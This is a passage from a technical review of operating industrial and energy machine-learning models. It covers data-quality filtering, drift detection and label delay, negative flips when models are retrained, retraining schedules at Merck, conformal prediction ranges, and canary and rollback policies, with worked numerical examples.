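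The scorer's average error in the DQSOps trial was 0.63, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 2.8. The scorer and the formulas therefore give the same result for windows far from the threshold, but may give different results for windows within half a point of it.

A plant like Uddeholm could filter its training data without the learned scorer. The pump model reads only the first two minutes of each cycle, or 120 one-second windows. At 0.94 seconds per window, scoring with the formulas would take less than two minutes per cycle and about nine and a half hours for a year's 300 cycles. One computer could do that overnight before a retraining, and the plant would have one fewer model to maintain. The learned scorer is worth maintaining where many machines need live scores.

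### Discarding the failures

The threshold of 90 is a sign of a deeper problem with quality scores. Three of the five dimensions measure how far a window differs from what is usual: accuracy counts anomalies, and timeliness and skewness compare the window with past data. A broken gauge produces unusual readings, but so does a working gauge on a leaking furnace. The formulas don't distinguish between the two, even though the pump model is meant to predict the leaking cycles.

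Suppose 15 of a year's 300 cycles fail, and a strict filter removes 141 of the 300 (47 per cent). If failing cycles tend to get low scores, the filter could remove all 15. The model would then learn only from successful cycles, much as it does when its own alarms stop failing cycles early, and it would rarely or never raise an alarm. If the team applied the same filter to its test data, the tests would include no failing cycles and so would not reveal the problem.

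The objection applies to filters that treat unusual data as bad data, and a plant can avoid most of the damage by separating the two. Missing readings and physically impossible values are measurement faults, so discarding them loses little information about the process. If a window of data is only unusual, an engineer should look at it before anyone deletes it. The maintenance log may show whether the gauge or the furnace was at fault. A team should also count how many failing cycles each threshold removes and compare all thresholds on the same unfiltered test set.

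Live data need even more caution. If the system withholds a prediction whenever the quality score is low, the operator may get no prediction during a leak. Showing the prediction with a warning about the data would be safer.

Renggli and colleagues clean data differently because they have observed that some dirty records affect the final model far more than others. Their method, CPClean, starts from the plausible ways to repair the data. If ten readings are missing and each has three plausible values, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible versions of the training set. If the models trained on all these versions would make the same predictions for a set of validation examples, the data need no repair. Otherwise, CPClean selects the record whose repair should reduce the disagreement most, a person corrects it, and the process repeats until the remaining uncertainty no longer affects the predictions.

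CPClean can do this efficiently only for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the answer from the most similar past examples, and it uses them as a stand-in for other models. With a small dataset, a plant could try a cruder version on its own model. If 40 pumping cycles look doubtful and the tree ensemble trains in seconds, an engineer can retrain it 40 times, leaving out a different doubtful cycle each time, and first investigate the cycles whose removal changes the predictions most.

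## Changes after release and how they are monitored

Even clean training data describe only the past. After release, the process can change while the model's parameters stay the same. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a silent failure, in which the software stays available and returns technically valid answers while its predictions get worse. Response times and error logs, which engineers watch in ordinary software, still look normal.

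### Drift and corruption

Let X be the inputs a model reads and Y the outcome it predicts. Their joint distribution splits into two factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y).

Three kinds of drift are each a change in one of these factors, while data corruption is a fault in the recording:

- Covariate drift changes P(X) and leaves P(Y|X) alone. An unusually cold winter brings more days at −15 °C, but demand on such a day is what it always was. The model may still do badly, because it has seen few of them.
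- Concept drift changes P(Y|X). Once households have replaced their oil boilers with heat pumps, they use more electricity at −15 °C than before.
- Label shift changes P(Y) and leaves P(X|Y) alone. A poor batch of seals might raise the share of failing pump cycles from 1 in 20 to 1 in 5, although a failing cycle looks the same as ever.
- Data corruption alters the recorded X while the physical process carries on unchanged. The broken pressure converter, with readings a hundred times too small, is an example.

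Label shift can sometimes be corrected without retraining the model. Suppose a model gives a pump cycle a 30 per cent chance of failing, and that figure was reliable when 1 cycle in 20 failed. If 1 in 5 now fails, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by (0.20/0.80) / (0.05/0.95) = 4.75, which raises the chance to 67 per cent.

Corrupted data and process drift need opposite responses, but both are often called data drift. *An Overview of the Prospects and Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of energy management, lists sensor wear, recalibration and seasonal changes together as causes of data drift. If the data feed is corrupted, the model still describes the process correctly, and the plant should repair the feed. Retraining on the faulty readings fits the model to the fault, so its predictions go wrong again once the feed is repaired. If the process itself has drifted,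 the readings are accurate and should not be corrected. For example, rescaling a leaking furnace's pressure readings to match last year's would hide the leak.

Corrupted data can also look like concept drift. When clocks go forward in spring, a program that stays on winter time records the demand at 18:00 as demand at 17:00. Every hour still occurs once a day and the weather is normal, but the evening peak appears an hour earlier. Before retraining, an engineer should check the readings against a second instrument and find out whether the change began exactly when software was updated.

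### Sudden, slow and recurring change

Drift can be abrupt, gradual or recurrent. *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025) finds all three in electricity demand in the Canadian province of Alberta. The pandemic and wildfires changed demand abruptly, while rooftop solar panels have gradually offset demand growth from a rising population. Extreme cold and little wind together brought new winter peaks in two areas, which the study treats as a reason to allow for recurrent drift. The changes also differed by place, and load in the South planning region fell by 6.5 per cent.

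Forecasters can plan for some drift without a drift detector, because the changes that cause it have projected dates. Debnath, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* that Dominion Energy, the main electric utility in Northern Virginia, has requests to connect about 70 gigawatts of large loads, driven by data centres. That is nearly three times the utility's record demand. About 25 gigawatts already have projected connection dates, up to 2031.

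The lockdowns of 2020 came with almost no warning. *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021) trained three kinds of neural network on load and weather data from before the pandemic, then used them to forecast a day ahead for ten weeks without adjustment. Their average error varied widely from day to day and peaked above 10 per cent around days 40 to 60.

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, 2020) significantly reduced the errors of traditional models by adjusting forecasts to new data as it arrived. They also used Italy's lockdown to anticipate how French demand would change.

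But a model can adapt too much to a temporary change. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) describes forecasts for France and Germany that extended the low demand of spring 2020 into the future. Demand recovered, but the forecasts were unrealistically low for much of the year ahead.

Another approach is to give the model the information it lacks. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) corrected existing forecasts with a linear formula based on how much people were moving about. Fitting the formula required very few lockdown observations. A lockdown causes concept drift for a model that uses only weather and dates, because demand is now lower for the same weather and day of the week. Adding mobility data turns much of that drift into a change in an input.

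### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The most common detectors compare recent inputs with the training data. For an input such as outdoor temperature, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures D, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is also the statistic behind Uddeholm's timeliness value. The test raises an alarm if D is larger than chance would plausibly produce. For samples of n and m readings, the limit at the 5 per cent level is about 1.36 · √((n + m) / (n·m)).

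Whether a D of 0.1 triggers an alarm depends on the amount of data. With 30 readings in each sample the limit is 0.35, so there is no alarm. With 3,000 in each the limit is 0.035, and the same D triggers one. An alarm therefore means that the distributions differ, whether or not the difference matters, and with enough data they nearly always differ. The limit also assumes independent readings. Consecutive hourly temperatures are similar, so the test raises false alarms on them more often than the nominal 5 per cent.

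The population stability index (PSI) sorts the values into bins and adds up the changes:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the share of training data in bin i and aᵢ the share of new data. Say that half of the training days were below 5 °C, 30 per cent were between 5 and 15 °C, and 20 per cent were warmer. The new shares are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Bin | Training share | New share | Contribution |
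|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 °C | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| 5 to 15 °C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Above 15 °C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |

The index is about 0.063. A common rule of thumb is to ignore values below 0.1 and treat values above 0.25 as a major change, but this does not account for the amount of data. When nothing has changed, the index for B bins still averages about (B − 1) · (1/n + 1/m) by chance, where n and m are the sample sizes. For 30 new days and 300 training days that is 0.073, so an index of 0.063 would be no evidence of drift. With 3,000 independent readings in each sample, this average is only 0.001 and the shift would certainly be real.

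*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) compared detectors on shifts of four sizes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test detected 30 per cent of the smallest shifts, after an average of 7.4 days, and 90 per cent of the largest, after 2 days. The population stability index (PSI) detected 40 per cent of the smallest but averaged 1.6 false alarms, compared with 0.2 for KS. Maximum mean discrepancy, a more elaborate test, detected no shifts of any size.

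Average detection delay can be misleading because it covers only the drifts that a detector found. A detector that caught one drift in ten, on the first day, would have a short average delay despite missing the other nine. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes this limitation and recommends reporting average delay alongside precision, the share of drift episodes detected and the number of alarms per unit of time.

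### When the inputs look normal

Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate drift with electricity companies, which forecast demand from smart-meter data. The normal pattern changes when customers install solar panels or buy electric cars.

A model might forecast the electricity demand of 1,000 homes from the temperature, the hour and the day of the week. If each home uses 1 kilowatt at noon on a sunny day in May, the model correctly forecasts 1,000 kilowatts. If 200 of the homes install solar panels over the next few years, and each home's panels produce 3 kilowatts at noon, the grid has to supply only 400 kilowatts, but the model still forecasts 1,000 on the same kind of day. If residents also buy 100 electric cars in those years, charging them at 7 kilowatts each adds 700 kilowatts to demand in the early evening.

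A KS test on the temperature and the calendar finds no change, because it checks only the input distribution P(X), and the change is entirely in P(Y|X). Making the test more sensitive would only produce more false alarms. Total daily demand may not change much either, if the cars add about as much energy in the evening as the panels save at noon, so it is better to record the forecast error for each hour separately. *Solar Photovoltaic Assessment with Large Language Model* (2025) notes that models trained only on net load (demand minus solar output) tend to make large errors around noon and when load changes quickly. It addresses this by also giving the model past solar output and a simple solar forecast.

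Many load models also take yesterday's demand as an input. Their forecasts partly follow a slow change in demand, and a test on that input can detect it. Input tests are least able to detect such a change for the model that uses only weather and calendar data, which also adapts to it least.

Even a model that knows the total solar capacity can go wrong if the panels are in new places. *SolarBoost* (2025) derives a bound for a model that treats a whole region's panels as one plant and scales its forecast by r, the growth in total capacity. On top of the ordinary error comes a term of up to

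E|f| · Σ |r · cᵢ(old) − cᵢ(new)|,

where cᵢ is the capacity in district i and f is the output per unit of capacity. If two towns have 10 megawatts each and one of them adds another 10, r is 1.5. The model then in effect assumes 15 megawatts in each town, when the true figures are 20 and 10. The differences add up to 10 megawatts. With panels producing a fifth of their capacity on average, the extra error can reach 2 megawatts. It disappears if both towns grow at the same rate.

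Electricity prices can drift in the same way. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) examines market data in which a larger share of solar power was associated with lower prices in 2020. Market disruptions later weakened this link, and high solar output did not consistently bring low prices.

### Watching the error rate

The other type of detector uses the model's errors, so it can detect concept drift directly. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) lists two established examples, the Drift Detection Method (DDM) and Adaptive Windowing (ADWIN).

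DDM counts each prediction as right or wrong. For a demand forecast, wrong might mean off by more than 5 per cent. After i forecasts with an error rate of pᵢ, the statistical uncertainty is sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i). DDM remembers the values of p and s at the point where their sum was lowest, and raises an alarm when

pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3·s_min.

If a model's error rate was lowest after its first 400 forecasts, at 5 per cent, s_min is 0.011 and the limit is about 0.083. If the true error rate then jumps to 25 per cent, the running average rises slowly because it still includes the first 400 forecasts, which were mostly correct. The alarm comes after about 46 more forecasts, which takes two days if forecasts are hourly and a month and a half for a pump that runs once a day.

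ADWIN avoids some of this dilution. It keeps a window of recent errors, tests different points for splitting it in two, and drops the older part when the average error of the two parts differs by more than chance would explain. Neither method can distinguish drift from corruption, because drift and corruption both make predictions worse.

### Waiting for the true outcome

Error-based detectors need labels, which arrive late. If each label takes L days, r labels arrive per day and the detector needs k of them to detect a change, it raises an alarm about L + k/r days after the change. If k is 46, detection takes about three days for hourly demand forecasts whose meter readings arrive a day later. It takes 60 days for a plant that makes one batch a day and waits two weeks for laboratory results. Some labels never arrive. For example, if a pump is stopped because of a failure warning, no one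 can observe whether it would have failed.

Until labels arrive, the plant has only the immediate signals, which are the inputs and the predictions. Naveed and colleagues point out in their review that a change in the predictions is visible without labels but does not show that the predictions have become less accurate. The two kinds of signal are most useful together.

| | Errors as before | Errors have risen |
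|---|---|---|
| Inputs as before | No sign of a problem | Probably concept drift; also check the clock and the instrument that measures the outcome |
| Inputs have changed | Covariate drift that the model can handle, or labels too recent to show the damage | Corruption, unfamiliar conditions or several changes at once; check the feed before anything else |

Label delay also complicates experiments. Nobody can score a forecast made four hours ahead until four hours have passed, and a trial that updates the model sooner gives it data it would not yet have in real use. *A Behavior-Guided Online Probabilistic Forecasting Method for Electric vehicle Charging Loads* (2026) avoids this by updating the model only when the observations for each forecast are available. The method tracks changes in drivers' behaviour at ten real charging stations. Compared with the best competing methods, it reduced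 the mean squared error by 15.3 per cent one hour ahead and 16.8 per cent four hours ahead.

### Nine Swedish households

In *DA-LSTM*, Bayram, Aupke and colleagues (2023) tested drift alarms on smart-meter data from six apartments and three houses in Sweden. Each household had about a year of readings at ten-minute intervals, and they used roughly the last two months for testing. The model, a neural network designed for sequences, forecast the next hour of consumption from the previous two hours.

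Once a day, the detector used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which also appears in the Uddeholm quality score, to measure how far that day's distribution of consumption was from that of all earlier days. It then compared this distance with those it had recorded before. If the probability of a distance that large was below a chosen level τ, the system updated the model on the new data. The alternatives were never to update or to update every day.

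| Updating | Average error | Cloud cost, all nine households |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 8.00% | None |
| After an alarm, τ = 0.07 | 7.36% | €42 |
| After an alarm, τ = 0.10 | 6.73% | €61 |
| After an alarm, τ = 0.15 | 6.04% | €76 |
| Every day | 4.39% | €212 |

Daily updating was the most accurate in eight of the nine households. The most sensitive alarm setting gave up much of that gain but cost 64 per cent less. (For one house, the paper puts the saving at 53 per cent. Its own figures, €8.45 against €15.93, give 47 per cent.)

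The method that Bayram and colleagues present as needing no drift threshold avoids a fixed limit on the distance, but someone still has to choose τ, and the results depend heavily on that choice. With τ at 0.07, three apartments had no alarms at all, even though daily updating would have cut their errors by 46, 14 and 40 per cent.

It is less clear that the alarms triggered updates on the right days. More alarms were associated with lower errors, but the extra updates might have helped regardless of when they were made. A fair test would compare the alarms with the same number of updates on randomly chosen days, and none of the baselines did this.

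Some of the drift may also have been ordinary summer variation. The model for the first apartment was trained on data from 18 August to 24 June and tested on the following two months, so its training data included hardly any of July. The data date from 2005 to 2008, too early to show much about rooftop solar or electric cars.

### Do drift alarms predict a loss of accuracy?

*Interpretable Model Drift Detection* observes that input drift need not reduce a classifier's accuracy if the new data are far from the decision boundary and on the correct side. For example, if the good pump cycles start to reach even lower pressures, the inputs have drifted but every alarm decision is still right.

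*Interval Load Forecasting for Individual Households* (2023) found a similar mismatch in homes with electric cars. A statistical test showed a significant difference between training and test data whether or not the lockdown was included. The average percentage error was about 8 per cent higher outside the lockdown than during it, but the test did not show which period was harder to forecast.

Even correct alarms may do harm. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) examined 29 experimental configurations, measuring the test-then-train error, for which each new example first tests the model and then trains it. The number of correct alarms correlated with a higher error in 12 configurations and a lower error in two, with no significant correlation in the other 15. One possible explanation is that repeated alarms about a single drift make a model discard useful knowledge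 several times. However, the finding is fragile. The main analysis counted an alarm as correct if it came within 200 examples before or after the drift, and the result changed considerably when the researchers no longer used a symmetric window.

*DriftGuard* (2026) reports a close link between data drift and accuracy in supply-chain forecasts. A shift of 10 to 15 per cent in the data raised the weighted percentage error from 4.8 to 12.6 per cent, and a shift of more than 30 per cent raised it to 21.7 per cent. A combination of detectors found 97.8 per cent of the drifts, after 4.2 days on average. The system's response then reduced the errors to 6.9 and 9.8 per cent respectively.

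The most informative comparison, *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025), supports both sides. It studied models that predict failures of hard drives at Backblaze and of computing jobs at Google and Alibaba. It used three versions of the KS test, none of which needed labels: one on all inputs, one on the most important inputs, and one on a compressed summary of the inputs.

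The version with all inputs worked best on the Google data but never raised an alarm on the Alibaba data. There, the model performed like one that is never retrained, with a score (AUROC) at least 4 per cent below the alternatives. The other two versions raised so many alarms on the Google data that they used more energy than daily retraining. Each dataset still had at least one version that preserved accuracy and used less energy than a fixed retraining schedule, about 7 per cent less for Backblaze, 10 per cent for Google and 40 per cent for Alibaba.

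A plant should therefore test a detector on the plant's own past data rather than choose one by reputation. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) offers a sensible way to score the alarms. If retraining would improve the model's F1 score by g, a correct alarm earns g points and a missed one loses g. An alarm about a trivial change also loses points. An electricity company could apply this by retraining its model for each month of the past three years and measuring the improvement. A good detector would have raised its alarms in the months with the largest gains. Whether to retrain or go back to an older model after a live alarm is a separate decision.

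### Monitoring in practice

Evidence on how well monitoring works in live systems is scarce. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources on monitoring models in production, of which 37 were academic and 57 were other sources such as preprints and tool websites. Of the 78 that present an approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report an offline or controlled one, and only nine report one in live production. Most of the unevaluated claims come from tool websites. The review cites only one evaluation in manufacturing, of the rule-based data checker DaQL, and only one source on models that run on edge devices.

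Changes in the inputs are among the properties monitored most often in the sources. Concept drift is monitored least often, in only two sources. This is a concern for tasks such as forecasting electricity demand in a town with many new solar panels, but the count exaggerates the gap. The reviewers excluded detectors that researchers had tested only on benchmarks, and many of the included sources describe monitoring predictive performance, which would reveal concept drift once the outcomes are known.

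The most frequently reported difficulty, in 31 sources, was tracing a problem to its cause. Existing tools are much better at detecting a problem than at showing whether a broken data feed or a changed process caused it.

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries. Of these, 77 per cent monitor their systems, and 47 per cent do so mainly with automated tools. Finding and fixing a problem takes one or two days for 44 per cent of them, and from three days to more than a week for about 40 per cent.

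Only 34 per cent of respondents, or about 31 people, answered the question about difficulties. The extra work and cost of monitoring made up 40 per cent of the difficulties they reported, including learning and modifying tools and fatigue from false alarms. Set-up accounted for 31 per cent, especially choosing what to measure and where to set the thresholds. Integration with existing systems made up 21 per cent, and data problems, including missing labels, 8 per cent. Few respondents were in a position like Uddeholm's. Most deployments were in the cloud, and only 6 per cent used edge computers, so the low figure for missing labels may not hold in factories.

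A utility that tests five inputs every day for each of 200 substation models gets ten false alarms a day at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the same rate that would overwhelm the pump model's data checks. If each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, an engineer spends five hours a day on them.

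## Testing a model that is continually retrained

When a plant retrains its model, the regression test that protects ordinary software stops working as intended. An engineer who edits the pressure converter expects all the old tests to pass. Retraining, however, refits every parameter, so the new model can differ from the old one on any input. The new model will almost certainly get some cases wrong that the old one got right, even if it is better on average.

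### Negative flips

Suppose a plant tests two versions of a fault classifier on the same 1,000 cases. The old version gets 95 per cent right and the new one 96 per cent. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. The change in accuracy equals the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so the same gain of one point can hide very different numbers of new mistakes:

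| Where the new version's 40 errors fall | Positive flips | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| All on cases the old version also got wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Independently of the old version's errors | 48 | 38 |
| All on cases the old version got right | 50 | 40 |

In the last row, 4 per cent of all cases are newly wrong although accuracy has risen. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives a similar example, in which two updates have the same net effect but one causes 1 negative flip in 10 cases and the other causes 3. Because the pump model predicts a number, a team could count a negative flip whenever the old version puts a cycle on the correct side of the alarm threshold and the new version does not.

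Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate, building on earlier work on "predictive churn". They argue that new mistakes can break software that uses the model's output, and that companies therefore update their models only sporadically.

New data cause only some of the flips. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values. Both were right on 78.3 per cent of the test images, but they disagreed on 10.4 per cent. If half of those disagreements were images that only the old classifier got right, replacing it with the other would cause about 5.2 per cent negative flips without improving accuracy. A plant should therefore train its old version twice on the same data, with different random starting values, and measure the flips between the two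 before attributing flips to new data.

Training can also discourage negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan and colleagues' focal distillation penalises the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, more heavily on cases the old model got right. When the two models had the same design, it reduced negative flips on a standard set of photographs from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29 to 30.47 per cent. Averaging many networks reduced negative flips further, to 1.70 per cent, but required 187 million parameters instead of 12 million.

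Flips are more common when a classifier has to learn new categories, as it would if a plant added a newly discovered fault. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, measured a flip rate of 9.15 per cent when a photograph classifier learned new categories, and their method reduced it to about 6 per cent. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) studies the case closest to ordinary industrial retraining, in which a team adds new data to the old and trains again. This also causes many flips, and the paper proposes mixing the weights of the old and new models to reduce them. Tree ensembles have no matching weights to mix, but a pump model that trains in seconds could instead average ten ensembles with different random seeds, with very little extra computing time.

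Some negative flips, where a retrained model fails a test case that the previous version passed, are desirable. Once many homes in a town have solar panels, for example, a retrained model should forecast much lower demand at noon, and a test based on the old demand would block the better model. It is sensible to keep two sets of test cases. The first checks permanent physical rules, such as that pressures are positive, and every version must pass it. The second contains recorded outcomes, which should expire, and the team should set a limit on negative flips among the recent ones. A test set also becomes less useful each time it helps to choose a version.

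### Retraining every five batches

How often to retrain a model is partly an empirical question, and Merck has published an unusually detailed study of it for one product. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 1,200 batches of a chemical for the semiconductor industry, made over five years. A random forest predicts one quality value of the finished product from laboratory measurements of the raw materials and from conditions such as the season. Merck can use the predictions to choose which raw-material lots to combine before it starts a batch. During the five years, one supplier moved production to another site, which affected about 30 per cent of the batches.

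The researchers compared each error with the width of the control range, the distance between the upper and lower control limits. An error of up to a quarter of the width counted as good, up to half as mediocre, and anything larger as poor. If the error was more than half the width, a batch predicted to land exactly in the middle of the range would land outside it.

Without retraining, many errors were larger than the width of the control range, and some were more than twice that width. Retraining every 100 batches, or roughly twice a year, helped only slightly. Retraining every five batches reduced out-of-range predictions by about 80 per cent, both after the supplier's move and under gradual drift.

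In a second set of results in the same paper, retraining helped less. After the supplier's move, retraining every five batches halved the number of mediocre predictions but left 70 to 75 per cent of the poor ones. The paper does not define "out-of-range", so the 80 per cent figure may cover only the very largest errors. Under gradual drift, mediocre predictions fell by only 5 to 15 per cent when the model trained on all past batches. A model trained on only the latest 100 batches was erratic under the same drift. When Merck's team retrained it every 100 batches, some kinds of bad prediction became up to 40 per cent more common than with no retraining.

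Gao and colleagues also tested searching again for the forest's best settings, such as the number of trees, at every retraining. This hardly affected mediocre predictions, but reduced poor ones by 10 to 20 percentage points. They advise against doing it routinely, because it lengthened training by 40 to 60 per cent and poor predictions are rare. The extra time seems a weak reason, because training a forest on only 100 batches probably takes seconds. Their better reason is that comparing settings requires data, and a 100-batch window has little to spare.

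The researchers preferred a fixed schedule to drift alarms, arguing that an alarm comes only after predictions have already gone wrong. That is true of detectors that monitor prediction errors, but the supplier's move was visible in the raw-material measurements, which Merck has before production starts. A detector that monitors inputs might therefore have detected the change in the first new lots. Merck still couldn't have corrected the model at that point, because no batches made from those lots were finished. The study did not test any drift detector. For larger datasets, the choice of training window also affects energy use. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues found that retraining on only recent data used up to 25 per cent less energy than retraining on all the data.

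Retraining a model every five batches leaves too little new data to approve each version individually. At about 240 batches a year, Merck would release 48 versions a year, with five new batches on which to test each one. If a version handles all five without a failure, Merck can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails on less than 45 per cent of batches.

A manufacturer can test the retraining procedure with a backtest, which is a trial on recorded production data in their original order. For example, the program trains a model on batches 1 to 100 and predicts batches 101 to 105, then trains on batches 6 to 105 and predicts batches 106 to 110, and so on. Across 1,200 batches, this produces 220 versions of the model and 1,100 predictions, each for a batch that was not in the training data of the version that predicted it. A fair backtest gives each version only the laboratory results that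 had arrived by the time it would have been trained.

### A range instead of a number

Conformal prediction puts a range around a prediction, based on the errors the model has made on cases outside its training data. In the simplest version, a team sets aside n past batches and sorts the model's errors on them by size. It then takes q, the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and gives the range for a new batch as

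prediction − q to prediction + q.

With 99 batches and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. If the new batch resembles the others, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all the errors, so there is at least a 90 per cent chance that it is no larger than q. This holds for any distribution of errors, but it assumes that the batches were equally likely to arrive in any order, which is not true when the data drift.

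Merck used a variant called CV+, which takes the errors from cross-validation so that every batch can also be used for training. Its worst-case guarantee is weaker, at roughly 1 − 2α coverage, or 80 per cent here, although actual coverage is usually close to 90 per cent.

The point predictions followed the general trend but caught only 1.9 per cent of out-of-control batches, those whose quality falls outside the control limits. When the researchers flagged every batch whose 90 per cent range crossed a control limit, they caught over 80 per cent.

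Gao and colleagues do not report how many good batches the ranges flagged or what share of the alarms were correct. The share of out-of-control batches caught is not enough to judge the rule, because an alarm on every batch would catch them all. With frequent retraining, the ranges were about half as wide as the control range, so they extended about a quarter of the control range's width on either side of the prediction. The new rule therefore raises an alarm for roughly every prediction in the outer quarters of the control range. For example, if 50 of 1,000 batches are out of control, the rule catches 40 of them, and one in ten of the 950 good batches has a prediction in those outer quarters, there are 95 false alarms alongside the 40 correct ones.

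Much of the improvement may therefore come from making the alarm more sensitive, which a plant could also do by setting tighter limits on the point predictions. A fair comparison would set both methods to raise the same number of false alarms. Merck may be able to tolerate many false alarms, because a warning before production only means choosing a different combination of raw materials, but a plant that stopped a running process at each alarm could not.

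The 90 per cent guarantee is also only an average over all batches. If 5 per cent of batches are out of control, the ranges could miss every one of them and still contain 95 per cent of all outcomes. The ranges contained more than 90 per cent of outcomes for middling batches but less than 90 per cent near the upper control limit, where the point predictions were also worse. The researchers think the most likely cause is that an unmeasured factor affects the extreme batches.

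They consider the problem less serious in practice because Merck chooses materials whose predicted quality is in the middle of the range, where coverage is good. But they measured coverage by the batches' actual quality, not their predicted quality, so good coverage in the middle is weak evidence of good coverage for batches that were predicted to end there but did not.

Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall within their predicted ranges, is also useful for monitoring. It fell below target without retraining and approached 90 per cent when the model was retrained every five batches. If only 75 of the last 100 outcomes fall within their ranges, an engineer knows that the ranges are too narrow without needing to choose an alarm threshold.

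### From backtest to live use

A shadow deployment can show whether a new version works with the plant's live systems, which a backtest can't. The new version receives live data and the team records its predictions, but the old version still makes the decisions. This can reveal a sensor value that arrives too late for the prediction, or a unit conversion that differs between the training program and the live one. In a shadow test of the pump model, the team would still not know how the cycles that the old version stops would have ended.

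In a canary deployment, the new version handles a small share of the work before it takes over completely. A website can send it one visitor in a hundred. A plant with one furnace would have to divide the work by time, for example by letting the new version decide every fifth cycle, and a heating company could use its forecast every fifth day. If the new version does badly, the team restores the previous one, which is called a rollback. This requires keeping the old model together with the software that prepares its data. A rollback can undo retraining on corrupted readings, but the old model will still receive bad readings until the sensor is fixed.

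Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, built these steps into an automatic policy and tested whether they help. Their system retrains only when a drift detector has raised an alarm, at least 70 per cent of the labels in the training window have arrived, and the old model has lost about five points of accuracy. If there are signs of trouble but not all three conditions are met, it alerts a person instead.

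A retrained model first handles 20 per cent of the cases until 300 of them have labels, and then handles all cases until another 600 have labels. It replaces the old model for good only if

(positive flips − negative flips) / √(positive flips + negative flips) ≥ 1.

For the fault classifier above, this value is 3.2 if the new version makes no new mistakes, but only 1.05 if all its errors are new. Both values pass, though the second result could easily be due to chance. The system rolls back if the new model does clearly worse than the old one, if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the incoming data look corrupted.

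The researchers compared this policy with six others on 13 streams of data, eight of them real and five with faults or drift that they had added. The rivals were:

- never retraining
- retraining on a schedule
- retraining at every drift alarm
- retraining at every drift alarm, with a canary
- retraining at a drift alarm only if the expected gain exceeds the cost
- alerting a person without ever retraining

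A policy's score, or utility, was the number of correct predictions minus the costs of retraining, alerts and rollbacks.

No retraining policy was best overall, although the researchers had expected their new one to win throughout. When one retraining counted as much as one wrong prediction, either scheduled or alarm-triggered retraining had the best average score on every stream. On four streams, the new policy beat both of these and never retraining, but only when one retraining counted as much as many wrong predictions. On one of the four, for example, it had to count as much as 41 to 1,013 wrong predictions.

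### Why the canary lost

Removing the canary test from the policy also removed rollback, because the system can roll back only during that test. When retraining required few resources, this change raised the policy's utility on 11 of the 13 streams. On the flight data, the gain was equivalent to about 3.3 percentage points of accuracy. In a separate comparison, adding a canary test to plain alarm-triggered retraining lowered utility on 11 streams.

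The canary rejected many models that would have been improvements, averaging up to 57 rollbacks per run on one stream. When the evidence is unclear, the system keeps the old model, which is cautious for ordinary software because the old version still works, but after drift the old model is already known to be failing. Even on a stream with subtle data corruption, designed to show the value of rollback, scheduled and alarm-triggered retraining did better than the canary in all 30 runs.

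These results are a good reason not to assume that a canary always helps, but they don't show whether one would help in a plant. The experiment weighted every error equally, and Sadeghian and colleagues warn that unequal costs may change the ranking. Suppose a new pump model raises 50 fewer false alarms but misses 5 more failures. Under equal weighting, that is a gain of 45 correct predictions. But if a missed failure costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the 5 additional missed failures would cost the plant as much as 100 false alarms, twice what it saved.

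The canary in the experiment would not have prevented this, because it also compares the number of correct predictions. A plant needs to include its own costs in both the canary's test and the evaluation. The plant should also look at the worst periods, because a few terrible days can matter more than the average. The canary did somewhat better on that measure. Adding it to alarm-triggered retraining reduced the largest drop in accuracy on 6 of the 13 streams.

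The cost of retraining varies just as much. Retraining costs less than a single error if it takes seconds and a wrong prediction spoils a batch, but as much as many errors if an engineer spends two hours approving each version and a wrong forecast wastes a few euros of fuel. The cautious policy is more attractive in the second case because it retrains less. In 30 runs on a stream with one abrupt change, it retrained a total of 60 times before the change, compared with 510 times for retraining at every alarm.

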